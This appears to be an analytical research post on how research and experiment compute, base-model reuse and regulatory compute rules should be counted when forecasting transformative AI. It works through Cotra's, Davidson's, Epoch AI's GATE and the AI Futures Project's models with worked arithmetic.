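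The final run became cheaper, but the research behind it probably didn't. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. A forecaster who looked only at final runs would see costs falling while the developer's total spending was rising quickly.

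Post-training has also grown much faster than pretraining. Epoch AI cited one estimate that developers could scale up reasoning training tenfold every four months, but expected this pace to last little more than a year because post-training would soon take up much of the total training budget. The table extends its example to show how such growth affects a family of ten models when only the pretraining cost is shared.

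| Pretraining, shared | Post-training, per model | First model | Average of ten | Next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $2 million | $202 million | $22 million | $2 million |
| $20 million | $2 million | $22 million | $4 million | $2 million |
| $20 million | $20 million | $40 million | $22 million | $20 million |
| $20 million | $200 million | $220 million | $202 million | $200 million |

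In the first row, the average model costs about a ninth as much as the first model. In the last row, it costs almost as much as the first, because the shared base is only a small part of the cost and each model needs so much training of its own.

Some post-training can be shared too. A developer could teach a model to reason once, then make separate versions for law, medicine and programming. DeepSeek's six students all learned from the same reinforcement learning run. If $180 million of the $200 million in the last row went to general reasoning training that all ten models could use, the average would fall from $202 million to $40 million. How much models can share therefore depends on how late in training they diverge.

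### How long a base model stays in use

Base models also have a limited life. One argument for replacing them frequently is that a new base that is cheaper to run could pay for itself within a few months. Companies have spent billions of dollars a year on inference, while a new final training run might cost tens or hundreds of millions.

Suppose a company spends $6 billion a year on inference, half of it on its main model. That model then costs $250 million a month to run. A replacement that is 40 percent cheaper to run saves $100 million a month, so a $200 million training run pays for itself in two months. A 40 percent saving is roughly what we would expect from a replacement released three months later if the cost of running a model of a given ability falls tenfold a year. If that cost falls threefold a year, the replacement would be about 24 percent cheaper, and the same training run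 would take a little over three months to pay for itself.

These are guesses, and the forum poster who made the argument had low confidence in it. Replacing a base takes staff time and new experiments, as well as the final training run. The old base may also have been unusually good, since the developer chose it after many trials and spent months adjusting the post-training to suit it. A new base could make the product worse in places, which the developer would have to fix.

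The savings might not require a new base. Some of the fall in running costs comes from better post-training, which can make an older or smaller base good enough, and some comes from newer chips. One forum user thought leading developers did a main round of pretraining about once a year and updated the results in between. That seems more plausible to me than a new base every two months, but I haven't seen public evidence that settles it.

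If developers replace bases often, fewer models share each one. In Epoch AI's example of a $20 million base, with $2 million of post-training per model, the average cost per model is $4 million when ten models share the base and $12 million when two do. The research still carries over, because developers can train a new base with the old recipe or on data that an older model produced.

Because developers replace bases often, leaving P out of a forecast is also risky. The first transformative model may need a base that developers pretrain only shortly beforehand. Existing bases show that developers have been able to afford pretraining so far, but developers will still have to pay for the next one.

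### Reuse among open models

We can observe reuse more directly among models that anyone can download. Many of these are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and often record which model they started from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these records to draw family trees covering 1.86 million models.

One of their examples, IBM's Granite 3.1, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Its 18 direct children were 5 fine-tuned models and 13 quantized versions, which store the same parameters less precisely so that the model needs less memory. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned models, had children of their own. Some other lineages on the site continue for nearly 40 generations.

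Counting every descendant would exaggerate how many new systems share the base. If Granite's base had cost as much as V3's, $5.566 million, dividing that among all 147 models would give $38,000 each. But if fine-tuned models made up the same share of all descendants as of direct children, only about 41 descendants would be new systems. Dividing the cost among those 41 and the original would give about $133,000 each.

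Fine-tuning often changes what a model is for. Laufer and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model and its parent had different task labels in 23 percent of the cases they could compare. Developers also tended to specialise, and fine-tuned models usually listed fewer languages than their parents.

Another popular base is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), a study of how to predict a model's performance from its ancestry, used 143 models from that family. Developers had made some of them by merging the parameters of several existing models. Costs are harder to assign to a merged model, since it may draw on several rounds of fine-tuning that different people paid for.

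Most models on Hugging Face have no recorded parent. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of parents and children across about 320,000 links, or roughly one for every six models. Reuse is probably more common than this, because the study could include only the relationships that developers had recorded.

The trees also leave out shared research. Alibaba released Qwen1.5 in several sizes, and the study treats each size as the start of a separate family, though the sizes presumably shared much of their recipe. A model distilled from Claude or GPT-5 might be recorded without its teacher. The trees are therefore better evidence of how widely developers share pretraining than of how widely they share research.

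### Counting a base model's compute in its descendants

Anyone adding up the compute behind several related models has to decide how many times to count the base they share. Denain and Wu's rule is to count shared pretraining once, which gives a total of 2.935 million chip-hours for V3, R1-Zero and R1.

Regulators instead want to know how much training went into a particular model, regardless of who paid for it or how many other models use the same base. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI models, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier model.

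Under that rule, every descendant's total includes the full compute of its base. V3 would count as 2.788 million chip-hours, R1-Zero as 2.884 million, and R1 as 2.829 million if its count excludes R1-Zero. (The law counts operations, but chip-hours show the same effect.) These add up to 8.5 million, almost three times what DeepSeek used. Including the base makes sense for judging one model, but adding up such totals would greatly overstate the industry's compute use.

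The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models normally treat a company that modifies somebody else's model as the provider of a new model, with legal duties for its changes, if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company can't find out the original figure, the cutoff is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model that poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

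Most of the adaptations described above would fall far below a third. R1-Zero and R1 together took about 5 percent as many chip-hours as V3, so another company could have done the same work on V3 without becoming the provider of a new model. Growth in post-training could change this. In Epoch AI's example, if dollars roughly track FLOP, $2 million of post-training is 10 percent of the original $20 million. Post-training would pass a third at about $6.7 million, which would take about two months if it grew tenfold every four months.

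None of these rules fully settles whether to count the compute used to train a teacher model. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include the training of a larger model that supplied its data, but doesn't answer. The EU's AI Act mentions synthetic data generation as part of training compute, which covers running the teacher but not necessarily training it. Fine-tuning DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student took about 2,300 chip-hours by the estimate above, and creating the examples took another 5,000. Including the training of R1 and its base would add more than 2.8 million chip-hours.

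## Forecasting models: what each way of charging does to the date

A regulator who counts a base model's compute in every descendant will overestimate how much compute the industry has used. A forecaster can make a similar mistake with research by counting experiments that developers have already run as part of the compute a future system still needs. How far this mistake moves the forecast date depends on how quickly the available compute is growing.

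The models that followed Cotra's report still estimate when somebody will have enough compute to train a sufficiently powerful system. They also include more factors beyond the training run, such as the research that makes training cheaper and the chips that run the finished system.

### The run that sets the requirement

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, extended Cotra's framework for Open Philanthropy. He estimates when we will have AGI, which he defines as AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. In his model, what AI can do depends on the effective compute in the largest training run:

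effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

"Software" measures how much each FLOP achieves compared with a FLOP in 2020. If better algorithms get the same result from half as many operations, software has doubled.

Davidson's best guess is that AGI would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. AI that could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, would take 10^32. Like Cotra, he assumes that experts first have two to five years to experiment and design the run, and he doesn't count their experiments toward the 10^36.

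Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) also ties the share of tasks that AI can automate to the largest training run. It lets developers make up for some missing training with extra inference. In one of its examples, a model trained with 10^30 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^31 if it can use 100 times as much compute for each task. This works only up to a few orders of magnitude.

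The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, starts with a nearer milestone, the full automation of coding. According to the group's 2026 update, the original version estimated the effective compute needed for this from time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete about half the time. The estimate is therefore based on the record of real models instead of on brains or evolution.

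### Where experiments enter

In Davidson's model, software research needs both labour and physical compute for experiments. AI systems can gradually take over the labour, but a shortage of chips can still hold research back. Davidson estimates from past data that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research has produced about 1.25 doublings of software. He expects this cumulative spending to grow by about 25 percent a year once investors recognise what AI is worth, which would double software every 2.2 years.

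Experiments therefore use some of the world's compute in his model, but he doesn't count that compute toward any single system. The experiments bring the date forward by making later training runs more efficient.

*GATE* measures research in dollars and divides compute only between training and inference. Its equation for software, leaving aside an upper limit, is:

yearly growth rate of software = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

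S is the current level of software and I is research spending. θ sets the overall pace. If φ is positive, each improvement makes the next one harder to find. λ determines how much extra spending helps. With a λ of 0.5 (an invented value), a developer would have to spend four times as much to double the growth rate.

Researchers in this model cost money but use none of the chips available for training and inference. Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the paper, objected that it didn't discuss the share of compute that goes to experiments. He thought research was using more compute than either training or useful inference. If experiments take half of all the chips, a model that leaves them out overstates the compute available for everything else by a factor of two.

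The AI Futures Project's model separates experiment compute from training and inference. It bases the split on assumptions about how AI companies behave, not on a calculation of the best split. One of its uncertain inputs is how much research would slow down with a tenth as much experiment compute.

### Running the copies

A trained model can't replace a workforce until there are enough chips to run it. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* gives the example of an AI that can do half of all cognitive tasks when there is only enough compute to run one copy. He therefore counts a task as automated only when there is enough compute for AI to replace all the people doing it.

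This second condition rarely delays automation in Davidson's model, because a large training run needs a huge number of chips that can later run copies of the trained AI. Chips that perform 10^36 FLOP in a year average about 3 × 10^28 FLOP per second. If each copy needs 10^16 FLOP per second, they can run about three trillion copies. Both the 10^36 and 10^16 figures are for 2020 algorithms, and Davidson gets roughly ten trillion copies with further assumptions. If AGI took only 10^28 FLOP to train, the same calculation would give about 30,000 copies. He warns that below this level there might be too few copies to speed up research much.

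With so much compute available for running models, developers could let a weaker model think for longer. Davidson believes this could reduce the training needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude. Including this effect brings his best-guess date forward by about five years, more than any realistic charge for experiments would delay it.

Copying also gives increasing returns, meaning that twice as much compute can produce more than twice as much work. *GATE* treats training as a fixed cost and points out that any number of copies can use the resulting parameters. Suppose a developer has compute C and uses a fraction x of it for training. The rest runs (1 − x) × C copies, and suppose the work each copy does grows with training compute to the power 0.3, an invented exponent. Then:

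total work = (xC)^0.3 × (1 − x)C = x^0.3 × (1 − x) × C^1.3

Doubling C multiplies the total by 2^1.3, or about 2.5, because the number of copies doubles and the larger training run makes each copy better. If two rivals split the compute equally and each trained its own model, their combined work would be 81 percent of what one developer could do with all of it.

Other shortages limit these returns. Davidson roughly guesses that unlimited AGIs, without more machines and equipment, would raise world output only about sixfold.

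### Who pays in each model

In Davidson's model, a growing share of world output funds training. He doesn't model why investors would provide the money, and he calls his spending assumptions "hacky". *GATE* instead has a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who controls all investment in the economy and tries to maximize people's consumption over time.

| Model | Largest run | Experiments | Running copies | Who pays |
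|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Determines which tasks AI can do | Use compute and improve software | Must be enough to replace workers | The world economy, at assumed rates |
| *GATE* | Determines which tasks AI can do, with help from inference | Cost money but no separate compute | Compete with training for compute | A planner for the whole economy |
| AI Futures Project | Determines how close AI is to automating coding | Have an assumed share of compute | Have an assumed share of compute | A leading AI company |

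None of the three charges the whole history of AI research to the first transformative system.

Davidson's median date for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's framework gave with the same distribution of training requirements. About six years of the difference comes from early AI systems speeding up research and economic growth, and about two from faster growth in spending on training. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, on a development website, gives a median of 2045 instead.

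The AI Futures Project's forecasts concern coding, so we can't compare them directly with Davidson's. The group's December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model, largely because the group expected less help from AI before that point. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group's next update made only a small further change in the same direction.

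### Counting experiments twice

Suppose a company spends 1,000 on R&D compute in a year, with 900 for experiments and 100 for the final run. The system it wants needs exactly that much of each. A forecaster can compare the cost with the budget in four ways:

| Cost the forecaster counts | Budget the forecaster counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final run: 100 | Final runs: 100 | Correct |
| Everything: 1,000 | All R&D compute: 1,000 | Correct |
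| Final run: 100 | All R&D compute: 1,000 | Too early |
| Everything: 1,000 | Final runs: 100 | Too late |

In the last row, the forecaster counts the experiments twice. The company has already set aside 900 for them, but she expects the remaining 100 to cover them too. In the third row, she leaves them out.

Algorithmic progress can hide the same mistake. Suppose training the system would take 10,000 units with an old recipe, but experiments that use 900 units lead to a recipe that needs only 100. A forecaster who adds the 900 to the original 10,000 counts both the research and the extra training it made unnecessary. If she uses 100 for the training run instead, she has counted the benefit of the research. Whether she should also add the 900 depends on the budget she uses, as in the table.

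Astral Codex Ten's review of Cotra's forecast cites recent estimates that effective compute in leading training runs has grown 10.7x a year, with about 3.6x from more compute and 3.0x from better algorithms. The 3.6x covers compute in the runs themselves, so developers had already paid for their experiments separately. The 3.0x came largely from those experiments. A forecaster who uses the full 10.7x and also multiplies the training requirement to cover experiments therefore counts them twice.

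We can also ask whether the experiments were worth their cost. With OpenAI's 2024 split between experiments and final runs, a company that stopped all its experiments could make its next final run about ten times larger. If the whole field did this and algorithms stopped improving, the advantage would last only about two years, because algorithmic progress of 3.0x a year would have given the same tenfold gain in that time. This assumes that all algorithmic progress depends on experiments, but some comes from ideas that need little compute.

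Forecasts based on real models avoid most of the problem. If a future system needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best model, counting experiments for both systems multiplies both figures by the same number, so the ratio is still 1,000. A requirement based on the human brain isn't measured relative to an existing model, so the forecaster has to check that the requirement and the budget cover the same things.

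### How Cotra underestimated what research would buy

Cotra's largest known error was underestimating the benefit of research, which skewed her forecast far more than leaving out the cost. She started from Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68 percent a year. She assumed slower progress of 30 percent a year for a transformative model, partly because researchers can't test their methods on a system that nobody has built. The actual rate was about 200 percent a year.

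According to Astral Codex Ten, later research showed that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can vary by an order of magnitude depending on the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was easy by then, and researchers had already found most of the simple improvements, while more remained to be found for tasks at the frontier.

Davidson kept Cotra's slow rate to be conservative, but noted that a faster rate would bring AGI two to five years earlier. In 2025 John Crox put newer estimates of compute growth and algorithmic progress into Davidson's model, which moved the AGI date to 2030.

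Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year. At that rate, growth of twelve orders of magnitude would take about 22 years. At a factor of 10.7 a year, it would take less than 12.

### From a multiplier to a delay

If the available compute grows by a factor of g every year, after t years it is g^t times as large. To pay a bill that is m times larger, a developer has to wait until g^t equals m. The delay is therefore:

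delay in years = log(m) ÷ log(g)

Before rounding, the multipliers are 4.4 for MiniMax and 10.4 for OpenAI. The table shows the delay at two growth rates. The lower rate, 5x, is the initial growth rate of effective compute in Davidson's calculation once investors take AI seriously, and 10.7x is the recent rate.

| What the forecaster adds | Multiplier | Delay at 5x a year | Delay at 10.7x a year |
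|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments, at MiniMax's proportions | 4.4 | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |
| Experiments, at OpenAI's proportions | 10.4 | 1.5 years | 1.0 year |
| Evolution's search, on top of one lifetime's learning | 10^17 | 24 years | 17 years |

The same formula gives the size of the error when the cost and the budget don't match. A forecaster who counts experiments twice at OpenAI's proportions gets a date 1.0 to 1.5 years too late. One who assumes the whole R&D budget can go into a single run gets a date too early by the same amount. If Greenblatt is right that *GATE* leaves out a large use of compute, and that use takes half the total, the correction is only about five months at 5x growth.

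These delays may be slightly too long, because Denain and Wu's multipliers are in dollars. In the earlier example, OpenAI's multiplier measured in FLOP was 5.5, which would give a delay of about 1.1 years at 5x annual growth.

Davidson's full model lets us check the formula, because it gives dates for several training requirements:

| FLOP needed for AGI, with 2020 algorithms | Date in Cotra's framework | Date in Davidson's model |
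|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 | 2062 | 2050 |

Each extra order of magnitude delays Davidson's date by about two years, so a tenfold charge for experiments would also cost about two years. In Cotra's framework the delay is 2.3 years per order of magnitude in the first half of the table and 4 in the second, because growth slows down later in the century. (The rows also differ in how much harder full automation is than partial automation, so this is only a rough check.)

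### Could growth last for 17 orders of magnitude?

We only have to assume that growth continues for another year or two for a multiplier of 10, but for decades for evolution's search.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains why this is unlikely without a dramatic change in the economy. At the end of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI together used about 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute. OpenAI's compute had been growing about 4x a year, while the world's stock grew about 3x. If the two companies started with 20 percent and kept up that pace, they would use about 80 percent within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's chip supply.

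To keep growing 4x a year, the industry would then have to more than double its spending on chips and data centres every year. Epoch AI expects that spending to be around $1 trillion in 2027, or almost 1 percent of world output. After seven doublings it would be $128 trillion, more than the world's output today. That growth would be possible only if AI had already started to transform the economy, which is the event the forecast is meant to date.

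*GATE* also puts a physical limit on the world's usable compute of 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, assuming that the most efficient conventional chips possible run on 1 percent of the solar energy that reaches Earth. Even at that limit, the evolution anchor's 10^41 operations would take 500 years. Better algorithms would have to cut the number of operations at least 500-fold for the search to finish within a year. The paper also cites work by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggesting that the time needed to move data between chips could severely limit single runs beyond 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP.

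The figures of 17 and 24 years are therefore best read as lower limits. In Davidson's simple calculation, growth eventually falls to 2.5x a year, and at that rate 17 orders of magnitude would take more than 42 years.

### When the research share changes

Spending a constant share of the budget on research delays the forecast date by a fixed amount. Suppose a developer's budget starts at B and grows by a factor of g every year, and a fraction s always goes to the final run. After t years, the final run gets s × B × g^t. Lowering s from 1 to 0.1 makes every run a tenth as large, but the runs still grow by the same factor each year.

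If s changes every year, the slope changes as well. Suppose the budget grows 5x a year and the final run has to become 1,000 times larger:

- If the final run's share stays at 10 percent, this takes 4.3 years.
- If the share halves every two years, final runs grow only 3.5x a year, and it takes 5.5 years.
- If the share doubles every two years, final runs grow 7.1x a year, and it takes 3.5 years.

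The difference gets larger the further ahead we look. For a millionfold increase, a share that keeps halving adds 2.4 years instead of 1.2. A rising share can't help for as long, because it can't exceed 100 percent. If it started at 10 percent and doubled every two years, it would reach that limit in less than seven years.

Early in Davidson's model, the fraction of the world's AI chips that developers use for the largest training run triples every year. When they can't raise it any further, growth in effective compute falls from about 5x to 2.5x a year. A forecaster who treated the early growth as permanent would predict AGI too soon, even with the correct training requirement.

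The falling share of R&D in OpenAI's compute spending could slow the trend in a similar way. If the company's total compute quadrupled while that share fell from 74 percent to half, its R&D compute grew only about 2.7 times. The drop in share could be a one-time shift as the company gained customers. If the share keeps falling, forecasters should assume a lower growth rate.

### Training again from scratch

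Developers can sometimes use a better algorithm only by training a new model, and a forecast that ignores this may predict progress that is too fast. *GATE* assumes continuous training, in which developers keep adding compute to the largest run and never have to start again. It justifies this partly on the grounds that compute grows so fast that most of the total is recent.

Retraining from scratch is a bigger problem for a developer whose compute grows slowly. If the compute added each year grows fivefold, the latest year accounts for 80 percent of all the compute added so far. A developer who started again and trained for one year would lose only the other 20 percent, which growth would make up in less than two months. With growth of 1.5x, the latest year accounts for a third of the total, and the loss would take 2.7 years to make up.

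It could also matter if progress became extremely fast. Davidson thinks software might double within a month of the first AGI, because so many AI researchers would be working on it. He adds that having to run expensive experiments, or repeat training runs that take months, could slow this down.

Suppose software efficiency doubles every month and a training run takes four months. By the end of the run, the latest methods are 16 times as efficient as the ones it started with. Using them in another four-month run would give the developer 16 times as much effective compute, and a one-month run would still give four times as much. The developer can therefore keep up with its own research by using part of each improvement to shorten the next run. Its models would improve more slowly than the software, but they could keep improving.

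This gets harder when runs are already short, because setting up and testing a new model also takes time. Developers can avoid some retraining by updating an existing model, but a system that carries old parameters through many changes can end up weaker than one trained from scratch, as happened with OpenAI Five.

### What the next developer pays

If algorithms improve 3.0x a year, a developer needs a third as many operations to match last year's best model. Epoch AI notes that AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. Together, these trends would cut the cost of matching a given model by a factor of about 3.9 a year.

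At that rate, a final run that costs $100 million today would cost about $26 million in a year and $7 million in two. If the leader also spent $940 million on experiments, its total would be $1.04 billion. A follower that could skip all the experiments would pay about 1/160 of that total two years later.

Real followers won't save quite that much, since they usually have to run some experiments of their own. The 3.0x rate is also an average, and progress on a particular ability could be much slower or faster.

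A fall in the cost of catching up makes a second system likely soon after the first, which affects how much profit the first developer can expect. The lower cost doesn't make the first system arrive sooner.

### Charging the first system for everything

The argument for charging one-time costs to the first system is that its developer has to run the experiments now and can't ask later users to pay for them. This argument is most convincing when the new system is much larger than any before it, because results from small models may not hold at that size.

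The effect on the forecast date depends on how far back the forecaster counts. If a company's budget triples every year, its full history adds up to at most 1.5 times the latest year's budget. Charging the full history instead of the latest year alone then delays the date by about three months at 5x annual growth. Counting back to evolution delays it by decades.

The argument is weaker if less advanced systems come first. In Davidson's best guess, AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times less effective compute than AGI. He estimates that it could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. The companies that sold it could fund a lot of research, much of which would help with the next system. The developer of the first AGI would then have to pay only for the remaining experiments.

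If the requirement for AGI stays the same, Davidson's model gives an earlier date for AGI when the gap between partial and full automation is wider, because useful AI arrives sooner and has longer to speed up research.

### Charging the field

No single project paid for all the improvements that brought training costs down. A developer in 2026 uses methods from universities, competitors and earlier generations of its own models. Charging research costs to the whole field reflects this and lets a forecaster ask what would happen if research funding rose or fell.

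This way of charging changes the rate of progress instead of adding a fixed delay. Suppose compute for the largest runs grows 3.6x a year, but companies become so secretive that algorithms improve only 2x a year instead of 3x. Effective compute then grows 7.2x a year, and growing by six orders of magnitude takes 7.0 years instead of 5.8. For twelve orders of magnitude, the delay doubles from 1.2 years to 2.4.

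Secrecy slows progress because companies repeat each other's failed experiments. Davidson's model includes a penalty for adding researchers at the same time, since doubling the effort usually less than doubles the speed. He ranks this penalty as the model's third most important influence on how quickly AI goes from partial to full automation.

Spreading also weakens the reason to do research. *GATE* accounts for this with an optional "R&D wedge", which makes the planner underestimate the return on research and so invest less, much as a company ignores benefits that go to its competitors. Without the wedge, the model may overestimate the pace of progress, because real companies don't invest on behalf of everyone.

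The field also can't supply knowledge nobody has yet. A company trying to train the largest model so far can use what others have published, but it still has to test the recipe at the new scale. A forecaster who charges everything to the field should therefore allow for some experiments by the project itself.

### Leaving research out

The omitted cost is small next to the other uncertainties. Cotra's estimate of the requirement spans about 22 orders of magnitude, and counting experiments raises the requirement by roughly one. In Davidson's simulations, the 10th percentile for full automation is 2029 and the 80th is 2070, so a delay of a year hardly changes the range.

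Leaving research out is also correct if the forecaster compares the cost of a final run with the trend in final runs, as the first row of the budget table shows.

However, the comparison with 22 orders of magnitude can mislead, because uncertainty spreads a forecast in both directions, while an omitted cost always makes it too early. If the omission shifts the forecast by one year, the 10th percentile, the median and the 80th percentile each come about a year too early.

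Newer forecasts are also precise enough for a year to matter. Kokotajlo revised his forecast by about a year and a half in the AI Futures Project's first update of 2026, the same as the delay for OpenAI's multiplier at 5x growth. A forecaster who confused final runs with total budgets could cancel out several months of new evidence.

### Does expected reuse raise what investors will pay?

The first developer can raise money for a training run before it has any users to charge. Investors pay for the run because they expect sales of access to millions of copies, and perhaps other products built from the same base model.

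Suppose a system costs $100 billion to develop and has a 50 percent chance of working. If it works, it earns $60 billion a year until competitors catch up. With a two-year lead, expected earnings are $60 billion, less than the development cost, so investors should refuse. With a four-year lead, they are $120 billion. Reuse can make up for a short lead. If specialised versions of the system double its yearly earnings, a two-year lead is enough to cover the cost.

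More funding brings the date forward by the same formula that gives the delay. At 5x growth a year, doubling the budget for the first system brings the date forward by about five months. A tenfold increase brings it forward by 1.4 years, which almost cancels the delay from charging for experiments at OpenAI's proportions.

The trend already includes some of this effect. Investors expected reuse when they paid for the recent growth in training runs, so a forecaster who extends that growth shouldn't count reuse again. Only a further rise in their expectations would bring the date forward. Davidson allows for such a rise. In Cotra's forecast, spending on the largest run grows only 3 percent a year after it reaches about $200 billion, while Davidson expects it to keep doubling every three years until it reaches around 1 percent of world output.

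Investors will pay less when they doubt that a system will work, and less still because competitors can catch up quickly. If competitors can match the system a year later for a quarter of the cost, the developer may have little time to recover its research spending. As results spread, research becomes cheaper for the field but less profitable for whoever does it first.

Money may not buy chips quickly enough, either. *GATE* assumes that the cost of expansion rises more than quadratically with the rate of investment, and cites estimates that a chip factory takes about two years to build. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by around 30 percent that year. If investors suddenly offered ten times as much for a training run, higher prices would absorb some of the money, and the run would grow less than tenfold.
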